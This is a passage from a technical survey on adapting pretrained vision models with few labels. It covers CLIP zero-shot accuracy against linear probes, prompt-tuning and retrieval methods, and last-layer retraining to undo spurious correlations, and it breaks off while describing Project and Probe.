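A developer who has a few labelled images from the target distribution can train CLIP on them directly. Whether this helps depends on how well CLIP already classifies target images from class names alone, because a classifier trained on a handful of images can easily be worse than CLIP's zero-shot classifier.

### How many labels untuned CLIP is worth

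When Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), they trained linear probes on its image embeddings, using small numbers of labelled images per class. They then interpolated between the results to estimate how many labels the probe needed to match untuned CLIP on each dataset.

The probe needed a median of 5.4 labels per class to match untuned CLIP, but the mean was 20.8 because a few datasets needed far more. It needed about 16 images per class on ImageNet, or 16,000 labels in total, and about 184 per class on a facial expression dataset. On flower species and satellite images, one image per class was enough to beat untuned CLIP. The probe and the untuned model use the same embeddings, so these figures measure only how good the caption classifier is.

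### Why a few labels can lower accuracy

A simple model explains such numbers. Suppose the embeddings of two classes are centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ coordinates, and let $a$ be the length of $\mu$. The best classifier uses the sign of the embedding's dot product with $\mu$. It is right with probability $\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

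Someone with $k$ labelled images per class doesn't know $\mu$ and has to estimate it from the difference between the two class averages. The estimate contains noise in all $d$ coordinates, and accuracy drops to about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + d/(2k)}}\right).$$

With $d = 512$ and $a = 3$, the best possible accuracy is 99.9%. However, one label per class gives about 71%, four give 85%, and sixteen give 96%.

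The captions also supply a direction, and its error does not depend on $k$. If its cosine with $\mu$ is 0.6, the caption classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(0.6 \times 3)$, or 96%, which matches a classifier trained on sixteen labels per class. If CLIP represents the class names less well and the cosine is only 0.35, the caption classifier matches one trained on four labels per class. This variation is one plausible reason for the wide spread in Radford and colleagues' estimates.

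In this model, a developer can average the caption direction with the four-label estimate instead of choosing between them. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average scores 97%, slightly more than the captions alone. The four labels lower the score only if they replace the captions.

Experiments on ImageNet fit this. Singh and colleagues froze CLIP and trained a new classifier on its embeddings with 1, 5 or about 13 images per class. Averaged over the three settings, it scored 50.8% on ImageNet, compared with 67.9% for untuned CLIP. The gap was wider on the five shifted test sets, at 27.5% against 57.4%. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, instead started their linear probe from the caption head. With four images per class it reached 71.4%, up from 66.8% for untuned CLIP. So the estimate of 16 labels per class for ImageNet applies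 to a classifier trained from scratch, and fewer labels can still improve one that starts from the caption head.

### PromptMargin on fifteen target datasets

ImageNet photographs are easy for CLIP. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (Brahma, Roy and Biswas, 2025) adapts it to fifteen datasets, nine of them much further from ordinary web pictures: satellite images (EuroSAT), skin lesions (ISIC), chest X-rays, diseased plants, handwritten characters (Omniglot), quick drawings, traffic signs, textures and fungi. The other six cover birds, flowers, wild plants, aircraft, everyday objects (MSCOCO) and a small version of ImageNet.

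Each trial draws five classes at random and gives the model one or five labelled images of each, so $M$ is 5 or 25. There is no source dataset. The model sorts new images into those five classes, where random guessing would score 20%. The reported accuracy is an average over 600 trials.

Brahma and colleagues also wanted to know in advance whether a few labels would beat untuned CLIP. They measured how far apart the classes lie in CLIP's embedding space. Let $m_T$ be the average distance between the caption embeddings of two classes, and $m_V$ the average distance between their mean image embeddings, which takes a few labelled images to compute. The score is

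$$D = \frac{1}{m_T} + \frac{1}{m_V} - 2 .$$

A large $D$ means that CLIP barely separates the classes, which leaves room for labels to help. The PromptMargin paper reports scores for nine datasets. The last two columns give the method's accuracy.

| Dataset | $D$ | Untuned CLIP | 1 label per class | 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.15 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Aircraft | 0.73 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 86.5 |
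| EuroSAT | 1.30 | 47.7 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| Quick drawings | 1.32 | 61.5 | 74.8 | 85.2 |
| ISIC | 1.50 | 22.4 | 33.9 | 46.9 |
| Omniglot | 1.85 | 28.1 | 87.0 | 96.4 |
| MSCOCO | 8.99 | 18.6 | 56.1 | 78.7 |
| Wild plants | 9.38 | 26.5 | 66.1 | 85.4 |
| Traffic signs | 9.72 | 12.7 | 67.2 | 87.6 |

The last three rows need caution because Brahma and colleagues had no class names for these datasets. They gave CLIP placeholders instead and set $m_T$ to 0.1. Untuned CLIP therefore does about as badly as guessing, and the large gains show that the labels made up for the missing names.

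Over all nine datasets, $D$ has a correlation of −0.71 with untuned accuracy. Without the three that lack names, the correlation is −0.94, so the score does seem to track how well untuned CLIP performs. It is less useful for predicting how much labels will help. EuroSAT and ISIC have similar scores, but one label per class gained 31 points on EuroSAT and under 12 on ISIC. For Aircraft, the low score suggests not tuning CLIP, which was right with one label per class but wrong with five. The threshold of about 1 also comes from these same nine datasets, and nobody has shown that it holds elsewhere. A developer with 25 labelled images could instead run untuned CLIP on them and estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about ten points.

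PromptMargin builds on MaPLe, a form of *prompt learning*. MaPLe freezes both of CLIP's networks and learns a few extra input vectors. Some of these vectors go into the text network alongside the words of the caption, and a linear layer converts them into corresponding vectors for the image network. Training adjusts the vectors so that each labelled image is closest to the caption of its own class.

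Brahma and colleagues added two steps. They flip, rotate and recolour each labelled image to make many copies, then keep the ones whose embeddings are most similar to the caption of the class, so that each class has 15 copies to train on. This tends to discard copies in which the cropping has removed the object. They also add a penalty to the loss that spreads the classes out evenly. For $C$ classes with caption embeddings $t_i$ and mean image embeddings $v_i$, it is

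$$\frac{2}{C^2 - C}\sum_{i<j}\Big[\big(\|t_i - t_j\|^2 - \bar{m}\big)^2 + \big(\|v_i - v_j\|^2 - \bar{m}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average squared distance between captions. The penalty is zero when every pair of classes is the same distance apart, in pictures as well as in words.

Most of the improvement comes from the copies, although the paper's title features the penalty. On Omniglot with one label per class, MaPLe scored 77.8%. Adding only the penalty raised this to 78.5%, adding only the copies raised it to 85.5%, and adding both raised it to 87.0%. The results for wild plants follow the same pattern.

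Averaged over all fifteen datasets, PromptMargin scored 72.0% with one label per class and 82.8% with five, while MaPLe scored 69.0% and 81.9%. Adding four labels per class therefore raised scores much more than switching to the better method did, and the gap between the methods was smaller with five labels. PromptMargin clearly failed on chest X-rays, where it scored 21.5% with one label per class and 23.9% with five, hardly better than guessing. Presumably CLIP's frozen image network extracts little that distinguishes one lung disease from another, and adjusting its inputs with 25 examples does not change that.

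PromptMargin also beats WiSE-FT in the paper's comparison, by 72.4% to 65.3% with one label per class across the fourteen datasets that have results for both. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with MaPLe because the WiSE-FT figures come from an earlier paper, which first fine-tuned CLIP on a source dataset. WiSE-FT was also ahead by 11 points on MSCOCO.

Brahma and colleagues used the same training settings on every dataset, so they did not tune them on a large target validation set in addition to the 5 or 25 labels. However, the five-class trials make the task look easy, because telling five random aircraft types apart is much simpler than picking one out of a hundred.

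### Neural Priming replaces labels with retrieved images

If CLIP's pretraining data already include images of the target classes, retrieving those images may take less work than labelling new ones. Wallingford, Ramanujan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Neural Priming for Sample-Efficient Adaptation* with OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP-style models with public training data. They searched the captions of the two billion pretraining images for each class name, then used the model to remove poor matches, such as guinea pigs in the results for "pig".

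Wallingford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the surviving images in each class and blended the result with the caption head, giving the images more weight when there were more of them. This is the weighted average from the simple model above, with retrieved images in place of labelled ones. The rest of the network doesn't change.

With no target labels, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.8% on ImageNet and by an average of 3.8 points on six other datasets. The gains were largest for specialised classes. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 33.0% on 100 types of aircraft and from 71.7% to 79.8% on flower species. Accuracy on dishes of food hardly changed. Wallingford and colleagues suggest that the web already has many captioned pictures of food, whereas few people who post a picture of an aeroplane name the model, such as a Boeing 737-200.

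Their few-label experiments show how many labels per class would give similar gains. As a baseline, they built a classifier from the average embedding of the labelled target images in each class. For aircraft, this baseline scored 30.0% with two labels per class and 35.5% with five, so retrieval was equivalent to between two and five labels per class. It was equivalent to between one and two for flowers, and between five and ten for car models.

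Retrieval also helps when there are labelled images, but it helps less as their number grows. Neural Priming beat the baselines by 5.6 points on average with one labelled image per class, and by 2.0 points with ten.

On the shifted ImageNet sets the improvements were mostly small, for example from 57.1% to 58.3% on sketches. When Wallingford and colleagues used the unlabelled test images to select the most similar retrieved images, accuracy on sketches reached 60.0%. The gain on ImageNet-R was much larger, from 64.6% to 78.0%, but the 64.6% starting figure may be too low, because a competing method that only adjusts the wording of the captions reached 78.7%.

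To substitute for labels, Neural Priming needs class names that people use in captions and pretraining data that contain the right pictures. The Latin names of some flower species retrieved poor matches. It would have no usable names to search for with the traffic signs and plants for which Brahma and colleagues had only placeholder names, and one label per class made a large difference there.

### Few labels from the source

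Wang, Liu and Kong take their "few-shot" training images from the source distribution, as Singh and colleagues do with their "low-shot" images. Both papers' evaluations are therefore zero-shot, and measure how much robustness depends on having many source labels.

Singh and colleagues used three source datasets: ImageNet, with 1, 5 or about 13 images per class; iWildCam, with 1,370 to 25,931 camera-trap images; and Camelyon, with 3,000 to 30,000 images of tumour slides. They compared networks of several sizes and kinds of pretraining, and none was best in every case. MSN and DINO both learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. A larger MSN model did best on shifted ImageNet images, a smaller one on images from new cameras, and a small DINO model on slides from a new hospital. Untuned CLIP beat all of them on the shifted ImageNet sets but scored 51.6% on the new hospital's slides, where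 guessing gives 50%.

They also tested methods meant to improve robustness. The table shows three of them applied to CLIP, next to MSN with ordinary training. *Model soups* average the weights of several models fine-tuned with different settings. All scores are on the shifted images.

| Method | New cameras, 1,370 labels | New cameras, 129,809 labels | New hospital, 15,000 labels | New hospital, 302,436 labels |
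|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, ordinary training | 14.2 | 40.0 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| CLIP with LP-FT | 19.9 | 33.9 | 76.8 | 87.7 |
| CLIP with model soups | 16.8 | 35.1 | 78.7 | 89.6 |
| CLIP with WiSE-FT | 22.9 | 44.9 | 86.8 | 94.4 |

On new cameras, LP-FT and model soups beat ordinary MSN when labels are scarce but lose to it when labels are plentiful. At the new hospital, the reverse is true. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked with a full dataset will work with a small one.

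Singh and colleagues overstate the case for averaging weights when they single out WiSE-FT with CLIP as the only method that significantly improved robustness across datasets and amounts of data. For Camelyon, they tried three values of the mixing coefficient $\alpha$ and chose $\alpha = 1$, which is just the fine-tuned model, based on accuracy on source data. With $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy at the new hospital averaged only 60.0% across the smaller training sets, because half of each averaged weight came from the zero-shot model, which performed at about chance.

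On ImageNet, WiSE-FT did average the weights of the untuned and fine-tuned models, and the labelled images improved accuracy only slightly. It beat untuned CLIP on the shifted sets by 0.5 points with one image per class and by 1.0 points with thirteen. LP-FT, which starts from a random head, lowered CLIP's accuracy from 57.4% to about 23% with one image per class.

Accuracy on the target can even fall as the number of source labels grows. When Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on DINO's frozen embeddings, it scored 86.4% at the new hospital with 3,000 source labels, 83.9% with 15,000 and 82.7% with 30,000. In the WILDS experiment described earlier, which used a different model and test hospital, a single slide from that hospital raised accuracy by twelve points.

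This study also used more labels than its training sets contain. Singh and colleagues chose settings using the full source validation sets, which hold 50,000 images for ImageNet and 33,560 for Camelyon. The smallest ImageNet experiment therefore had fifty validation labels for every training label.

### Robust adaptation with 4 to 16 source images per class

Wang, Liu and Kong compared a wide range of methods by fine-tuning CLIP on 4, 8 or 16 ImageNet images per class, then testing it on ImageNet and four of its shifted versions (V2, Sketch, A and R).

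| Method | ImageNet, 4 per class | Shifted sets, 4 per class | ImageNet, 16 per class | Shifted sets, 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 66.8 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| CoOp | 70.3 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 59.2 |
| FLYP | 71.8 | 59.2 | 74.3 | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuning the whole image network | 70.9 | 60.7 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuning its top four blocks | 71.6 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 61.2 |
| SRAPF | 74.6 | 63.8 | 76.4 | 64.4 |

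All these methods improve on untuned CLIP, including on the shifted sets. But increasing the number of source labels from 4,000 to 16,000 barely helps on the shifted sets. SRAPF, which Wang, Liu and Kong propose, gains half a point on them, and FLYP loses almost a point while improving on ImageNet.

They recommend training only the top few of the image network's twelve blocks of layers, and say that this improves accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Their figures for the top four blocks show an improvement on only one of the two with each loss. With the contrastive loss, training those four blocks instead of all twelve raised the average on the shifted sets from 58.2% to 61.3%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.3% to 73.6%. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, it improved ImageNet accuracy but changed accuracy on the shifted sets by no more than 0.1 points.

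SRAPF trains those top blocks in two stages. The first stage adds 471,876 web images to the labelled ones. Wang, Liu and Kong found these by searching captions for the class names, much as Neural Priming does. They searched LAION-400M, a public dataset, because CLIP's own training data are private. The second stage uses only the labelled images. It repeatedly shifts their features, within a small limit, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model to classify the shifted features correctly too.

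Most of the improvement on the shifted sets comes from the web images. Adding them raised average accuracy there from 61.2% to 63.5% but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points. The second stage recovered that loss, and most of its benefit came from returning to clean labelled data. Without any altered features, it reached 75.8% on ImageNet and 64.2% on the shifted sets. Altering the features added a further 0.6 and 0.2 points, respectively.

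The web images raised accuracy by 4.3 points on sketches and 3.5 on ImageNet-R, but by less than half a point on the other two sets. This is probably because a search for "lemon" also finds drawings and paintings of lemons. SRAPF still uses no labelled target examples, but its training data probably include pictures much like the test sketches and paintings. The gain is unlikely to be as large on a shift that web images don't cover, and Wang, Liu and Kong warn that retrieval may not work well for highly specialised tasks.

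They chose settings and decided when to stop training using a source validation set, which is not counted in the 4, 8 or 16 images per class. They acknowledge that a large validation set like this is often unavailable in practice, and suggest that future work might build a substitute from retrieved images.

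## Retraining only the last layer to undo a spurious correlation

A classifier may rely on a spurious correlation, for example by looking for water to recognise ducks. Retraining only its last layer on a few hundred labelled images in which ducks and water are uncorrelated can fix much of the problem.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

The usual test for this problem is Waterbirds, which comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of landscapes, and a classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a *group*. The group sizes below come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte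 and colleagues, 2025).

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

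A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images but on none of the birds with an unusual background. Average accuracy on the source data hides this, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid x \text{ belongs to group } g\big).$$

Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy as long as the images within each group stay the same.

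In the Waterbirds validation set, bird type and background are already unrelated. But the CelebA validation set is as imbalanced as the training set, so developers have to build a balanced set by selecting images according to both hair colour and gender.

### The claim that the features are already learned

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network that fails on waterbirds in a forest has learned good features of the bird but gives them too little weight in its last layer.

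They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on their own version of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. The same network scored 93.7% when they replaced the background of each test image with plain grey. A network fine-tuned only on birds against grey scored slightly higher, at 95.5%. Even a network trained without any unusual backgrounds scored 94% on grey, although it scored only 38.4% on the normal test images.

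The network's score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network processes the two almost separately and adds up the results in the head. If so, changing the head's weights should be enough to correct the network's reliance on the background.

A small example shows how. Suppose the embedding has two entries. The bird entry $c$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and is correct for 90% of pictures. The background entry $s$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and matches the bird in 95% of source pictures. If both classes are equally common and $c$ and $s$ are independent given the class, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that the picture shows a waterbird:

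$$c\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.20\,c + 2.94\,s.$$

A linear probe trained by logistic regression on plenty of source data learns these weights. When the entries indicate different classes, the background entry determines the prediction, so accuracy is 95% on the source but 0% on birds with an unusual background.

Retraining the probe on data in which all four groups are equally common reduces the background's weight to $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, because the background matches the bird half the time. The score becomes $2.20\,c$, and accuracy is 90% in every group. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90% without any change to the embedding, but source accuracy falls by five points because the background was informative in the source data.

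### Deep Feature Reweighting step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR). Developers first train the whole network on the source data in the ordinary way, then discard its head. From held-out images they build a balanced set, keeping every image in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. They compute the embeddings $z_i$ of these images, rescale each entry to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a new head with weights $w$ and intercept $b$. For two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the head minimises

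$$\sum_i \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i + b)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 entries, far more than there are images in a balanced set, so a head trained without the penalty can fit chance patterns. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

To choose $\lambda$, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted heads on half of the validation set and compared their worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then drew ten balanced subsets from the whole validation set, fitted a head to each, and averaged the ten sets of weights.

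The smallest validation group has 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA, so each fit uses $4 \times 133 = 532$ images in Waterbirds and $4 \times 182 = 728$ in CelebA. Each fit draws different images from the larger groups, so by a rough calculation the ten fits together use about 1,170 different images in Waterbirds and 4,900 in CelebA. Someone also has to record the gender in all 19,867 CelebA validation images to find the 182 blond men.

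Xue and colleagues point out that the new head can overfit when trained on only a handful of target images, and Chen and colleagues found that other methods make better use of so few labels.

### Comparison with methods that train only on source data

*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the whole network on source data to minimise the highest group loss, which requires a group label for every training image. *Just Train Twice* trains without group labels by using one model to find likely minority examples, then training a second with more weight on those examples.

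The table below shows worst-group accuracy for these methods and three versions of DFR, and adds two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the model detects toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious feature.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
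|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR, head fitted to validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| DFR, head fitted to training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| DFR, minority groups kept for the head | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

DFR with validation data does about as well as group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where it scores three points lower. The 0.6-point difference on CelebA is well within the sampling error of about 2.4 points for each score, since the worst group has only 180 test images. On CelebA, DFR needs group labels for 19,867 images, while group DRO needs them for 162,770. As in the two-feature example, average accuracy on the source fell, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

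Only ordinary training used no group labels. Group DRO and Just Train Twice used group-labelled validation data to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should also train on it.

The last two rows fit the head to source training images. In the final row, Kirichenko and colleagues used the minority groups only to fit the head, not to train the network. Each Waterbirds fit then uses 224 images, 56 from each group, because the smallest group supplies only 56. Retraining the head raised this network's worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. On CelebA, using the blond men only for the head gave 89.0%, compared with 80.7% when they were used in both stages. Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation is that a network has already fitted its training images, so their embeddings differ from those of new images, and a head fitted to them transfers badly.

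Retraining the last layer also made accuracy depend less on how the original network was trained. Across eight combinations of training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after.

### What pretraining and source data each contribute

"Already learned" leaves open where the network learned its features. Kirichenko and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time:

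| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| DFR without ImageNet pretraining | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| DFR without training on source data | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Pretrained network fine-tuned only on the balanced set | 89.3 | 84.4 |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from ImageNet pretraining. Training a new last layer on the untouched pretrained network gets within about four points of full DFR, whereas the 4,795 source images are too few to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which has 162,770 source images, the network can learn most of the useful features without pretraining.

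In the last row, Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the source data and fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on balanced validation images. This lowered the score by less than four points on either dataset. The balanced labels therefore account for most of the improvement over ordinary training, and the large source set adds a little more.

### Tests of features from other training methods

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare the features that different training methods learn. If group DRO learns better features than ordinary training, it should keep its lead when both networks get a new head fitted to the same balanced data. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8% before retraining. Afterwards, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Over six image and text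 datasets, no method designed to protect minority groups kept a lead of more than one or two points. Group DRO's lead had therefore come mostly from a better head.

The choice of pretrained network mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with ordinary training and a stronger pretrained network, ConvNeXt. On FMoW, the satellite image dataset, they reached only 50% in the worst region. WiSE-FT reached 49.5% there without target labels, though with a different pretrained model. So it is doubtful that a badly weighted head is the main problem in FMoW.

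Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, make a related argument about domain generalization, where the target is a new domain. They claim that ordinary training may already learn sufficient features and that the remaining difficulty is fitting a robust linear predictor to them. They retrain the head on target labels only as evidence for this claim, and their own method is zero-shot. It estimates the mean and covariance of the embeddings in each source domain, uses them to bring the domains into a common form, and trains one linear predictor on the adjusted embeddings. It then applies an approximate version of the same adjustment to a new domain.

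### When the needed feature is missing

If the bird entry in the two-feature example were correct for only 60% of pictures, the best new head would be 60% accurate in every group. Adding balanced data could not raise that accuracy unless the embedding also changed.

To look for this limit, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to sort coloured digits into five classes, each with its own usual colour. They then retrained the last layer on digits with random colours.

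| Share of digits in their usual colour | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

A network trained without any link between colour and class scored 94.5% in its worst group. Retraining the last layer gets close to this as long as about one digit in twenty has an unusual colour. When colour predicts the class of every training image, retraining falls 17 points short, presumably because the network learned less about shape.

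In another test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, and in the hardest version the digit always matched the label too. In that version, Kirichenko and colleagues could not reliably recover the vehicle from the embedding. A network trained only on the digits and then given a new last layer distinguished cars from trucks with 61.4% accuracy, about as well as the network that had seen the vehicles in training.

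The same control weakens one of their successes. When coats and dresses replaced vehicles, the digit-only network reached 92.1%, again about as good as the network trained on complete images. So when the correlation is perfect, a high score after retraining need not mean that source training taught the network anything about clothes. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the network trained on complete images did better than the digit-only one.

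There are theoretical reasons to expect such failures. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) finds that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent rapidly learns the spurious feature and barely learns the core one. The analysis does not include large-scale pretraining, which supplied most of the useful features in Waterbirds.

Retraining only the last layer may not remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature, even with a large amount of data. ImageNet classifiers often rely on texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its head on a version of ImageNet in which artistic restyling had removed the usual textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on those images reached 81.4%. Both methods used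 about 1.2 million images, so the gap must come from the layers below the head. Lee and colleagues report that other shifts, such as corrupted pixels, also call for changes to earlier layers.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Some earlier studies found that retraining the last layer helped minority groups even when the retraining data were as imbalanced as the original training set. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority images separately for training the network and retraining its last layer, keeping the total number of images in each stage constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were more balanced than the data used to train the network, and it did harm when its data were less balanced.

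They attribute the earlier results to hidden balancing. Some methods equalise the classes, which needs no group labels but also changes each group's share of the data. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, but 2.9% if blond and non-blond people each supply half the data. In Waterbirds, class balancing raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% but lowers that of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, and no version of retraining without group labels beat ordinary training there.

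Automatic Feature Reweighting instead gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network gets wrong. If the network assigns probability $\hat p$ to the correct class, the example's weight is proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, with a further correction for class size. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $\hat p = 0.9$. Since the network tends to fail on minority groups, this partly balances the groups. Hill and colleagues think DFR, which uses true group labels, is probably the upper limit for such methods. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always ideal.

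Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, change the embeddings instead of the data. Training a linear probe usually favours small weights, through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of gradient descent. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. If the embedding has variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$, contributing an amount $v_k$ to the score takes a squared weight of $v_k^2/\lambda_k$, so a direction with variance 25 needs a squared weight 25 times smaller than one with variance 1. Backgrounds and other spurious features often lie along high-variance directions. *Whitening* transforms the embedding so that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. DFR rescales each entry separately, which doesn't achieve this, because a hundred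 entries that all vary with the background still form one direction with a very large variance.

Holstege and colleagues report that whitening improves robustness on the standard benchmarks and can also improve DFR. Whitening needs no group labels or prior knowledge of which feature is spurious.

Whitening removes the advantage a feature gets from its scale, but not the advantage it gets from its correlation with the label. In the two-feature example, a probe trained on plenty of whitened source data would make the same predictions as before and still rely on the background. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula that shows the same limit for simulated data in which the core and spurious features are equally noisy and the spurious one matches the label 90% of the time. If the noise around each feature's values of $\pm 1$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the whitened probe gives the core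 feature 46 times as much influence as the spurious one. With a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is only 1.7.

### Changes inside a group

Balancing the groups protects against a change in their proportions, but the images within a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several methods after altering the minority groups. DFR's worst-group accuracy dropped substantially on coloured digits. On Waterbirds, moderately changing the mix of species within the minority group lowered the scores of most existing methods. A developer who has balanced birds and backgrounds may therefore still need labels for species that were rare in the balanced set.

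## Two methods for adapting with 2 to 128 labels per class

Deep Feature Reweighting fits its new last layer to hundreds of balanced images, but a developer at a new hospital or camera site may have only four. *MixPro*, which Xue and colleagues propose, and Project and Probe are meant for that situation. Both are linear probes that also use source data to make up for the shortage of target labels.

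### Why an ordinary linear probe overfits

A two-class probe scores an embedding $z$ of $D$ numbers as $w^\top z$. It fits $M$ labelled examples perfectly if $w^\top z_i = y_i$ for every example, with $y_i = \pm 1$. These are $M$ equations in $D$ unknowns, so when $M$ is smaller than $D$ they almost always have a solution, whatever the labels are. With $D = 1{,}024$ and $M = 32$, the probe would fit all 32 examples even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on other pictures.

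The solutions form a 992-dimensional space. Gradient descent from zero weights leads to a solution that is a weighted sum of the 32 embeddings. That sum contains the difference between the classes, but also anything else that happens to separate the two sets of sixteen pictures, such as a brighter sky in one set.

The Gaussian model from the discussion of CLIP shows how much this costs, and what a developer could gain by letting the probe use only $d$ of the $D$ directions in the embedding. In that model the class centres lie at $\pm\mu$, $\mu$ has length $a$, and there are $k$ labels per class. If the $d$ directions retain a fraction $c$ of the length of $\mu$, accuracy is about

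$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c^2a^2}{\sqrt{c^2a^2 + d/(2k)}}\right).$$

With $a = 3$ this gives:

| Directions kept | Fraction $c$ retained | 2 labels per class | 128 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 1 | 71.0% | 99.4% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| 1, well chosen | 0.9 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 1, badly chosen | 0.2 | 67.8% | 72.5% |

With four labels in total, training on one good direction of the embedding works far better than training on the whole embedding. If the direction is bad, the result is slightly worse than with the whole embedding, and more labels hardly improve it. The directions therefore have to be chosen well, and since four labels are too few for that, Project and Probe chooses them with source data.

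### How Project and Probe works

In the first step, Chen and colleagues use the source data to learn directions $\Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_d$ in the embedding space. Each one predicts the source labels as well as it can while staying perpendicular to all the earlier ones:

$$\Pi_i = \arg\min_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{source}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\Pi^\top f(x),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi \perp \Pi_j \text{ for all } j < i,$$

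where $f(x)$ is the embedding and $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss. The first direction is just the ordinary source classifier. The later ones have to find other ways of predicting the same labels.

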